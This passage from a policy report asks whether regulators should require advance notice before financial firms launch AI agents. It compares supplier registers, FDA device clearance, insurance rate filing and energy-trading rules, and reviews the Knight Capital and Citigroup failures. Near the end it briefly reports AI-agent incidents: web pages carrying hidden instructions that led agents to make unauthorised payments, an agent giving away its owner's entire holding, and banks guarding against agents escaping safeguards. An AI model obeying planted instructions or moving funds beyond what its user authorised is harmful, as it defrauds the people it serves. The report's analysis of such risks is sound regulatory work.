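That saving is the only benefit the FCA put a monetary value on, and it is unrelated to suppliers. The FCA also expects supplier reporting to help it spot risks at individual firms, see where many firms rely on one company and respond faster when that company fails, but the total doesn't include these benefits. The FCA maintains that the benefits are likely to outweigh the costs, but its figures can't confirm this. Several respondents thought the real costs would be higher but did not supply alternative figures. Some pointed out to the PRA that the EU's equivalent rules had cost much more to implement.

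The FCA's consultation allows a rough break-even estimate. It put the cost of a disruption at a critical supplier at about £3.4 million, assuming that five firms use the supplier for the same type of service. The rules would therefore have to prevent about five to seven such disruptions in ten years to cover their costs. That seems achievable, since firms reported around 1,000 incidents to the FCA in 2023 and nearly a quarter of them involved suppliers. But notices only prevent disruptions if somebody acts on them, and the FCA acknowledged that the benefits depend on its ability to use the data "proactively and productively", which will take staff.

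A single notice takes the firm little time. The PRA's *Cost benefit analysis* (2024) estimated that completing one takes about 0.8 of a working day, compared with 37 hours for an American merger filing on the old form. The supervisor may well spend longer. A standard review takes the PRA half a day to two days, and about one notice in five needs specialists, who spend 10 to 100 days on it.

Based on these figures, if a similar duty for AI agents led to 100 specialist reviews a year, the work might occupy between five and 45 people full-time. A supervisor could not promise a prompt answer to every notice without hiring many specialists, which is a practical argument for letting firms proceed while they wait.

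### The EU's planned contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) to financial firms. Under Article 28(3), a firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and report on new ones at least once a year. It must also inform its supervisor "in a timely manner" about any planned contract for ICT services that support a critical or important function. It must do the same when a function that already depends on ICT services becomes critical or important.

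Firms have struggled to work out how these duties fit together. A consultancy asked whether the yearly report was separate from the register. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities jointly answered that submitting the register is generally enough (EBA, *Annual report on new arrangements on the use of ICT services*). The notice about planned contracts remains a separate duty. In February 2026, more than a year after DORA began to apply, someone asked the EU's insurance authority whether to send that notice as a complete new register, as only the rows that had changed, or in some other way. EIOPA (2026) rejected the question as outside its question-and-answer process.

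Some national supervisors have filled the gap themselves. Spain's markets supervisor, the CNMV (2025), tells firms to send an email that names the supplier, the function it will support, and the expected dates of signature and launch. Firms must also report whether they have done due diligence, whether they have an exit plan and how easily they could replace the supplier. The CNMV wants several months' notice before a firm moves critical infrastructure to the cloud, but asks for no more than 15 days for a specific low-risk service. It acknowledges each notice and may ask for more information. Like the FCA, it stresses that notification is not an authorisation process.

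The Spanish approach ties the length of notice to the risk, which would suit AI agents better than a single notice period. Its disadvantage is that a banking group active in several EU countries may have to learn several procedures, while a British firm will use one template for all three UK regulators.

### Notice after the contract

Australia's CPS 230, a standard on operational risk that took effect in July 2025, generally lets firms sign an agreement with a supplier before reporting it. Banks, insurers and pension funds must notify the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority as soon as possible, and no more than 20 business days, after entering into or materially changing an agreement for a service on which a critical operation relies. They also submit a register of their material suppliers every year. The main exception is a material offshoring arrangement, which firms must report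 beforehand. A Sydney bank whose agent runs on a model in an American data centre might therefore have to give advance notice because the model runs overseas, rather than because of what the agent does.

The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 requires a bank to notify its federal supervisor of a service contract within 30 days of signing it or of the start of the service, whichever comes first. The Act covers processing cheques, posting interest, keeping accounts and similar functions, and was not written with software that makes its own decisions in mind. The supervisor can examine the supplier's work for the bank as if the bank were doing it itself, which is arguably more useful than an earlier notice.

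For AI agents, the launch date usually matters more than the date the contract is signed. A notice sent after signing can still arrive before any customer is at risk. If an American bank signs a contract in January and launches its agent in September, its supervisor should hear about the supplier by around the end of February. But if the bank signed a general contract for a model two years ago and builds an agent on it now, the notice is long out of date.

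### How registers reveal a shared supplier

A register becomes much more useful when a supervisor combines it with those of other firms. Suppose forty banks buy savings agents from ten start-ups, four banks to each, and all ten start-ups rent the same model. If the supervisor looked only at direct suppliers, the market would seem diverse. The entries at rank 2, which cover the start-ups' own suppliers, would show that all forty banks depend on one model developer. China's reporting form for program traders has no equivalent, and the EU's AI Act database will not name the banks that use a product.

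Firms give each supplier's legal entity identifier, a standard code for companies, so that records from different firms can be matched. The FCA expects the data to help it trace firms' supply chains when a supplier fails. At present its supervisors have to contact firms to find out which are affected. The PRA's 2021 data on outsourcing, which covered fewer types of supplier, indicated that up to five firms relied on the same company for the same type of important service.

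The method has weaknesses with AI. The identifier identifies a company rather than a model, and one developer may offer a dozen models that fail in different ways. Banks can also get the same model from different suppliers, for example directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud. A bank that gets it through Amazon might list Amazon but not Anthropic, unless it considers Anthropic a critical link. Some suppliers have no identifier, so the firm enters "N/A" and the supervisor has to match names by hand.

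The UK regulators will also use the registers to decide which suppliers to recommend to the Treasury as critical third parties. These are companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Once the Treasury designates a company, the regulators can set rules for the services it provides to financial firms, and the company must itself report serious incidents to the regulators.

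In November 2025, the EU's supervisory authorities used the DORA registers to designate 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list included no specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The registers covered contracts from before most banks had begun trying agents, so later lists may differ.

### An agent bought and an agent built

Under the UK rules, a bank using the savings agent, which moves customers' deposits in search of better interest, would first have to decide whether the agent's supplier is material. If the agent stopped working for a weekend, a customer with £10,000 in an account that paid one percentage point too little would lose about 55 pence, which would not be intolerable. The harm could be serious if the agent sent the £10,000 to the wrong account.

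The definition covers a "failure in the performance" of a product as well as a disruption, so the bank should consider both. But firms must state on the form how many hours of disruption they could tolerate for each important service, and there is no comparable field for wrong decisions. A compliance officer who thinks mainly about outages could conclude in good faith that the supplier is not material, and the regulators would then not receive a notice or a register entry.

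If the bank does file, its report depends on who built the agent. A bank that buys the agent from a start-up lists the start-up at rank 1 and, if the bank considers the model critical to the service, the model's developer at rank 2. A bank that writes its own agent on a rented model lists the model's developer at rank 1. It does not list its own software, because no outside supplier provides it, even though that software contains the instructions, tools and permissions that largely determine what the agent can do.

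| Fact about the agent | Bought from a start-up | Built by the bank on a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supplier | Start-up | Model developer |
| Model developer | Listed if critical to the service | Listed |
| Type of service and business function | Yes | Yes |
| How easily the bank could replace the supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Model and version | No separate field | No separate field |
| Actions that need a person's approval | No field | No field |
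| Most money the agent may move | No field | No field |
| Behaviour in tests | No field | No field |

The bank could mention some of the missing facts in the short description of the service, but it does not have to. It can give the type of service as "Artificial intelligence & machine learning", which would cover both a tool that summarises complaints and an agent with access to every savings account. The bank must report the result of its latest risk assessment, but a supervisor could not tell from an answer of "satisfactory" whether anyone had tested what the agent does when two accounts pay the same rate or a receiving bank is close to failure.

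A bank could avoid the supplier rules almost entirely by running an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to use, on the bank's own servers. The FCA counts open-source software from outside developers as a third party arrangement, but the bank would have good reason to treat this one as immaterial because the developer could go bankrupt without interrupting the service. The agent could still move as much money as one that runs on a rented model.

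The most serious gap concerns changes in how a bank uses a model it already rents. Suppose a bank reports its contract with a model developer in 2027, for a tool that drafts letters to customers, and in 2028 gives the same model access to the payment system. The supplier, the contract and perhaps even the monthly bill stay the same. This is probably a significant change under the FCA's guidance, because it alters the risks of the arrangement, but most of the FCA's examples concern changes at the supplier or in its service. DORA is somewhat clearer, since firms must also report when a function that relies on outside technology becomes critical or important. But moving savings may already have been a critical function when people did it, in which case its status would not change when an agent took over.

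## How do medical devices, insurance pricing and energy trading handle advance notice?

American makers of AI medical devices can get future changes to their software cleared in advance, which none of the trading or outsourcing rules allow. US states differ in whether insurers must file a new price before or after they start charging it, so economists can compare the results. In 2024 the EU extended its notification requirement for algorithmic trading from financial markets to wholesale energy, and kept several of the original rule's gaps.

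### Clearance by comparison

Each year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives about 4,000 premarket notifications for medical devices, usually called 510(k)s after a section of the law. In a 510(k), the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance in tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 510(k) is the usual route for moderate-risk products, including most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. High-risk devices generally need full approval, backed by clinical evidence.

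The 510(k) is a notification mostly in name. Before 1990, a company could start selling its device if it had heard nothing from the FDA after 90 days. Congress then required companies to wait for an FDA order finding the device equivalent to an older one. The remaining difference from full approval is that the company has to show this equivalence instead of proving from scratch that the device is safe and effective.

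The FDA aims to decide 95% of these filings within 90 days, but it doesn't count the days it spends waiting for a company to answer questions. For filings received in fiscal year 2025, FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) reports that the agency met its 90-day target in 98% of cases, but that the average filing took 141 days, including 66 spent waiting for the company. A fifth of the decisions came within 60 days, and another fifth took 237 days or more.

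The FDA and the industry also share a goal for the total time, which was 124 days for 2024 filings. The actual average was 139 days, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Waits may have grown since then. The investment bank BTIG put the average clearance at about 156 days in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive. If a bank had to wait that long to launch an AI agent, the model's developer might release a newer version in the meantime.

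By June 2026, the FDA had cleared about 84% of the 2025 filings it accepted for review. Among the filings it ruled on, it found 95.8% equivalent, but this higher rate makes the process look more lenient than it is because it leaves out filings that never reached a ruling. Companies withdrew 229 filings and the FDA deleted another 157, while it formally refused only 143.

### How equivalence drifts

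A device that wins clearance can serve as the predicate for the next one. Each device may differ only a little from the one before, but nobody has to compare the latest device with the first, and the differences add up in what critics call predicate creep.

*Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 critique, traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that used an algorithm to test for illicit drugs. That kit was the predicate for software, cleared in 2005, that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. The software was the predicate for a test, cleared in 2008, that compares a tumour of unknown origin with 15 common types of cancer. All three products used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but a mistake in the cancer test could lead to a patient getting the wrong treatment.

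A predicate can also turn out to be faulty. Equivalence shows only that a new device is about as safe and effective as the old one, so the new device may repeat the old one's flaws. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that was recalled. It also attributes the problem to the FDA's failure to clearly define "intended use" and "indications for use", terms its reviewers applied inconsistently.

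AI devices often rely on predicates that contain no AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that came through the 510(k) route in 2024 and found that they relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not AI-based. The record of a predicate without AI is little help in predicting how the new software might fail, though the new device may still be a sound successor because the company has to submit performance tests.

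Some failures in medical devices show up soon after launch. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be as minor as a software fix, and these figures don't show how many faults the FDA's review prevented.

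Some evidence suggests that the review catches problems. In 2025 the software company Harrison.ai sought a conditional exemption from 510(k) filings for several types of radiology AI. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and followed their own plans for monitoring devices after launch. The FDA refused in April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had looked back at every filing it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It found that it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of weak test methods or results, even though many of the manufacturers had won clearance for similar products before.

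The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice when a change made a device worse. The FDA replied that doctors reading mammograms often cannot tell a correct cancer warning from a false one without a biopsy. The agency was defending its own role, and a hold for missing data does not prove that a device would have hurt anyone. Still, these filings contained relevant test results and somebody read them, neither of which is generally true of the EU's algorithmic trading notices.

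### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA's device rules are designed for products that stay largely the same after clearance, and a significant change normally needs a new filing. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution called a predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress wrote it into law.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which asks for three things:

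- a description of the changes the manufacturer plans to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their likely impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another filing, as long as it follows the plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that this does not give software general permission to learn on its own. A plan also does not allow new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement.

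*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for identifying patients with the disease and ruling it out in others. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients, and no patient could appear in both the training data and the final test. The FDA had agreed to these conditions before anyone knew how the retrained software would perform, so the company could not relax them after a disappointing result.

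Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers remained, since companies with very different levels of experience had got plans authorised. Part of the reason may be that the final guidance for AI devices appeared only in December 2024. Some companies may also struggle to predict in detail how they will want to change a product they have not yet sold.

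Use of predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It found 170 devices with plans in total, including some without AI.

Hospitals can't always find out which changes a device's change control plan allows. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that a device's public summary list the planned changes, the test methods, the required performance and how the manufacturer will inform users. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans reported all four elements they looked for, which included a plan for notifying users. For the radiology devices, the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and no preset drop in performance that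 would trigger retraining, though the FDA may have seen details that it did not publish. A change control plan mainly governs changes that the manufacturer decides to make, but software can also become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the code stays the same.

These plans have had little testing with the kind of model that runs most AI agents. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. It is much easier to specify how to retrain a program that reads lung scans than to list everything that might change when a bank moves its agent to a new general-purpose model.

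### Filing a price before or after charging it

In the United States, the states regulate most insurance. Nearly all of them require insurers to file their rates, or prices, for car and home insurance, but they differ on when insurers must file.

| System | When the insurer files | When it may charge the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before use | After approval, or in many states after a set period of silence |
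| File-and-use | Before use | At once or after a short wait, though the regulator may object later |
| Use-and-file | Within a set period after first use, often 15 to 30 days | At once |

Prior approval is a notify-and-wait rule if the regulator's silence counts as consent, and a licence for each price if it doesn't. File-and-use is usually a notify-and-proceed rule. Under use-and-file, the regulator gets no advance notice but still learns of each price within weeks.

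Some states mix the systems. Florida lets a property insurer either file 90 days ahead and wait for the review, or charge the new rate first and file within 30 days. An insurer that charges first may have to refund customers if the regulator finds the rate excessive. In 1999 South Carolina stopped requiring prior approval for car insurance rate changes of up to 7%, so that its regulator could concentrate on larger changes.

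California has one of the strictest systems. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, a rate takes effect 60 days after public notice if nobody intervenes. But consumers can request a hearing, and the regulator must grant a timely request if a household insurance rate would rise by more than 7%. Contested filings can therefore take much longer.

### What the insurance studies found

Prior approval does not seem to make car insurance cheaper on average. Scott Harrington, an insurance economist, compared US states from 1972 to 1998 in a chapter of *Deregulating Property-Liability Insurance* (2002). He measured price by the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims, since a higher share means customers get more for their money. Over the whole period, he found little or no difference between states with prior approval and the rest. But results varied more from year to year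 under prior approval, and more drivers ended up in last-resort pools for people whom ordinary insurers turn away. States did not adopt their rules at random, so part of the difference may be due to conditions in the states that chose strict regulation, such as claims that were already rising quickly.

Consumer groups cite California, where average spending on car insurance fell slightly between 1989 and 2010 while it rose by about 43% nationally, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *What Works* (2013). But California's highest court had also made it harder to sue insurers in 1988, a few months before Proposition 103 passed, which probably reduced the cost of claims. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the ruling from that of the proposition.

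*Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022), a study of home insurance, offers better evidence on speed. It measures how tightly each state restricted insurers' rates in practice, instead of relying on the name of the state's filing system. After losses from storms and other climate disasters, insurers in the strictest states changed their rates less often and by smaller amounts. They partly made up for this by raising rates in more lenient states, so homeowners there helped pay for disasters in the strict states.

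Some insurers stop selling instead. State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new applications there in May 2023, citing construction costs, growing exposure to catastrophes and the price of reinsurance. Delay was part of the problem, but even a faster decision on its rates would have left State Farm with a price it considered too low, because California did not then let home insurers base their rates on computer models of future wildfires or include the cost of reinsurance.

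This limits how far the insurance studies apply to AI agents. They mostly measure the combined effect of waiting for a regulator and having that regulator hold prices down. A bank that waited 30 days to launch its savings agent would lose a month's business, but nobody would force it to run the agent at a loss. Withdrawals like State Farm's are therefore a weak argument against a waiting period for agents. The finding that insurers adjust more slowly is more relevant, because a bank might put off a useful safety update if every change meant another wait.

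Illinois has the opposite problem. In July 2025 State Farm announced that it would raise home insurance rates there by an average of 27.2%. Advance notice gave officials time to object, and the governor did, but the state's insurance department had no power to reject the increase.

The insurance systems also depend on insurers being able to write down their prices. In most states, an insurer must charge the rates it has filed, usually as tables and formulas. An AI agent that devised a new price for each customer would break that rule unless the filing covered the model behind the prices. If it did, the regulator would need to know how far the model could depart from the tables.

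### A financial rule in energy markets

Electricity and gas traders in the EU have had to give notice of algorithmic trading since 7 May 2024. The duty comes from a revision of REMIT, the EU's law against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets, and closely follows the one MiFID II imposes on investment firms. It can apply to non-financial firms, such as a power producer or a large factory that trades its own energy.

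A company that trades by algorithm must notify the energy regulator in the country where it is registered and ACER, the EU agency that coordinates those regulators. The company only has to disclose that it engages in algorithmic trading, but the national regulator can then ask for the same details as a supervisor can under MiFID II.

Most companies can file through the online system where they already register as energy traders, according to ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024). In Italy, Romania and Slovenia they file with the national regulator, which also counts as notifying ACER. Either way, ACER can keep a single EU-wide list, whereas MiFID II notices go only to national supervisors.

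The letter also explains which common tools require notice. Companies must give notice of algorithms they build themselves or buy from a software supplier, however simple, and of programs that split up an order or redirect the unfilled part to another exchange. Standard order types, such as an instruction to sell if the price reaches a set level, don't require notice because their settings don't adapt to the market. Software that only suggests trades doesn't require notice either, since a person must still place the order or set up an algorithm to do so.

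REMIT's definition of algorithmic trading would clearly cover an AI agent that placed its own electricity orders, but not one that only gave advice. ACER's examples don't settle whether it covers an agent that fills in every detail of an order and leaves a trader to click to confirm it. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading in financial markets. One click probably meets REMIT's requirement of "limited human intervention", but a company could argue that its trader really checked each order.

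The EU had good reason to reuse a rule that many traders already knew, but it also copied the rule's gaps. The energy provision, as quoted in ACER's letter, sets no deadline and does not expressly require another notice when the algorithm changes. Like the share-trading firm in the earlier example, a power trader that replaced a simple program with an AI agent would probably not have to tell anyone.

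Little is publicly known about how regulators use the notices. ACER expected them to strengthen oversight and help manage the risks of advanced trading methods, but it does not appear to have published how many it has received or how often regulators asked for details. Energy and financial regulators discussed trends in manipulation based on algorithmic trading in November 2025 (ACER, 2025). New rules on reporting transactions and other data entered into force on 29 April 2026 (ACER, *REMIT Quarterly*, 2026). These rules may help surveillance more than the notices do, because they cover actual trades.

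In August, ACER published an account of how it was adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading. It had 453 possible breaches of REMIT under review at the end of June (ACER, 2026), but that total includes manual trading and cannot show whether the notices helped to find any of the possible breaches.

### What each system adds

| | US medical devices | US insurance rates | EU energy trading |
|---|---|---|---|
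| What the authority receives | Comparison with an older device, with test results | Prices and the case for them | Notice that the company trades by algorithm |
| Effect of silence | Sales may not begin | Varies by state | Trading may continue |
| How it handles changes | New filing, unless an authorised plan covers the change | New filing for each new rate | No express duty to report them |
| What it adds to the models from finance | Changes agreed in advance | Timing that varies with the risk | A test of moving a financial rule to another market |

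Florida's choice between waiting and risking a refund would be fairly easy to adapt to AI agents. A bank that was confident in its savings agent could launch at once if it agreed to repay any customer whose money the agent moved wrongly. A more cautious bank could file three months ahead and use the time to answer the supervisor's questions. A refund can almost completely correct an excessive insurance premium, but it could not undo a bank run, so the supervisor would still need notice before the launch of any agent that could help cause one.

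## Which failures of automated trading and AI agents could advance notice have caught?

In two well-documented failures of automated trading, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, an advance filing could have shown that the firm lacked an automatic limit on its total orders, but not the mistakes that triggered the losses. Notice would have helped less with the AI-agent incidents reported in 2026, often because no supervised firm had launched the agent. Some harms arise only when many agents interact, and a supervisor could not see those in any single filing.

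Suppose each firm had to send its supervisor a short notice before launch, covering what the system does, the limits on it, how the firm tested it and how to switch it off. Imagining such a notice after an accident makes the case for filing look slightly stronger than it is, because a supervisor with 500 notices to read beforehand would not know which line mattered.

### Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it accidentally traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

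The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had added code to its router so that its customers could take part. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

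A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders arrived with the setting switched on, that server ran Power Peg instead of the new code. Power Peg was originally able to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg afterward. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading.

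Knight had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened that morning, when its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the trouble started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

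A notice about the new code would have described the code Knight meant to install. It could not have mentioned the missed server, because nobody at Knight knew about it. A waiting period might not have helped either. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before it opened, so a 30-day wait starting at the approval would have made Knight miss the first day. Knight could still have made the same mistake a little later.

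Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that automatically stopped new orders. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the systems that sent orders, and its unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. Staff could watch positions on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

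If the firm had been required to state on a form what would automatically stop the router from sending too many orders, the accurate answer would have been "nothing". A competent reader could have acted on that answer without understanding the code.

Knight probably would not have given that answer. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have such controls and to keep a written description of them, which examiners could read. Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

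The written description was also incomplete. At first it left out a trading group that produced a significant share of Knight's orders. Until July 2012 it also omitted a market-making desk that had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after using test data to quote real prices. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he was supposed to certify that it did comply. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him noticed the difference.

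Knight would probably have answered a general request to describe the router's controls with a copy of these documents, which would have reassured the supervisor. Only a narrow question had much chance of exposing the gap. The gap was already illegal, so advance notice would have let the supervisor check Knight's compliance earlier, but it would not have added a new standard. The SEC investigated after the failure, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

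### Citigroup and the Nordic flash crash

The Citigroup case offers less support for advance notice, because the supervisor already had much of the relevant information and had spent years acting on it.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by their price. But the price feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one and the screen showed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader.

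A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft ones at once and confirmed the order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
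| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Remained available to trade until the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The selling lasted about 14 minutes and reached 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Nordic markets fell especially sharply, and Stockholm's main index briefly lost about 8%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

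The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, spreading each order over the day, which is one reason the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares rather than far more. A notice about the algorithm alone could truthfully have reported that it passed its tests. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order flowed through all of them.

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its hard block on each share was $2 billion, so on value alone a basket of 349 shares could have reached almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a block on the whole basket since May 2013. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one 11 days afterwards. A supervisor who had asked beforehand for the largest basket a London trader could send would have received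 an alarming figure, and Citigroup could have fixed the problem quickly.

The PRA came close to asking Citigroup for the information an advance notice would contain. It had criticised the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to firms across the market, asking them to assess their own trading controls and stressing the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In its March 2021 reply, Citigroup admitted weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listed 59 things to fix.

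That self-assessment was probably more detailed than any notice a bank would send before launching an agent, and competent people read it. But the PRA did not send its detailed response until 31 January 2022, ten months after the reply and three months before the crash. In the meantime, it told Citigroup that its controls still fell short and ordered an outside review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading. Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its own auditors and compliance staff found in these years, but the basket limit was still missing in May 2022.

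In this case the PRA needed to ask a specific question and set a deadline for the remedy more than it needed another document. A notify-and-wait rule can set a deadline for a new system, but it would have given the PRA little leverage over a desk that was already trading.

Citigroup's records also show how an accurate filing can become inaccurate when a firm later changes its controls. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, staff loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a sharp price move, raising its trigger from 5% to 15%. They did not review the change until after the crash. On another system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes raised it.

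In January 2021 the business asked engineers to switch off some duplicate checks, and a software bug also disabled a control against repeated orders. The firm found out in May, when an exchange noticed about 600 orders a second for a single share. The system had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it. If the firm had sent a notice that April, it could have listed the control in good faith, because it did not yet know that the control had stopped working months earlier.

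The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. BaFin, Germany's supervisor, fined the group's European broker €12.975 million for inadequate algorithmic trading controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The crash also led to an EU-wide review, in which ESMA found that most firms had pre-trade controls but these were not always robust.

### Incidents with AI agents

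Public evidence about AI agents is much thinner. It consists mostly of news reports and short database entries, which lack the sworn detail of an enforcement case.

In February 2026 an experimental trading agent gave its entire holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger on social media who had asked for a small donation. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, values the holding at $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) puts what appears to be the same loss at $250,000.

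A notice about this agent would have shown that it could send everything it held to anyone, without approval, in irreversible transfers. A supervisor could then have asked for a cap on each transfer. But the agent was one person's project, not a bank's or broker's product, so a duty on supervised firms would not have covered it. The case is more useful as a guide to what to look for in a bank's filing than as an example of a loss that notice would have prevented.

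Attackers have tricked other agents into making payments their users had not authorised. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two such campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers hid instructions in web pages that the agents read.

A filing could have shown that the agent read pages written by strangers and could also pay new recipients without approval, which is a dangerous combination. It could not have named the malicious pages, since attackers can create new ones at any time, but a supervisor who knew of the combination could ask the firm to test the agent against planted instructions, or to require a person's approval for the first payment to anyone new. The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial supervisor and a Cambridge research initiative, similarly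 argues that the implications of agents depend on their access and the controls around them, as well as on the model's abilities.

Sometimes the firm does not know about the agent. In October, Hale (2026) reported that US banks had detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts. A bank cannot give advance notice of an agent that someone else connects to a customer's account. If customers connected these agents, they were the deployers, and supervisors are unlikely to want a form from every customer. Notice from the companies that supply such agents might work better, if the supervisor has authority over those companies.

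Employees can create the same problem from inside a firm. The ai4fis newsletter *The joy of liability* mentions a Pennsylvania community bank that informed investors through an SEC filing after an employee used an AI app without authorisation. Management could not have filed beforehand, because it had not decided to use the app.

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) cites industry sources who said in November that banks were tightening controls to stop their own agents from going rogue. This precaution does not show that any agent had caused a loss.

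None of these cases clearly involves a loss caused by an agent that a supervised firm had decided to launch, which is the situation a notification duty would cover best. Banks may have been careful so far or may have quietly compensated customers, but there are too few public reports to tell which.

### When agents affect one another

All the cases so far began with one firm or one agent. Automated systems can also cause harm together, even when each works as intended.

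The best-known example is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by 998 points during a 36-minute episode, and according to ai4fis, shares in Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Official investigators traced the start of the fall to an investment fund's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

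A notice from the fund could have revealed that the program had no price limit, and a careful reader might have objected. But to foresee the spiral, the reader would have needed to know how other firms' algorithms would respond, and those firms' notices would have described ordinary, lawful trading.

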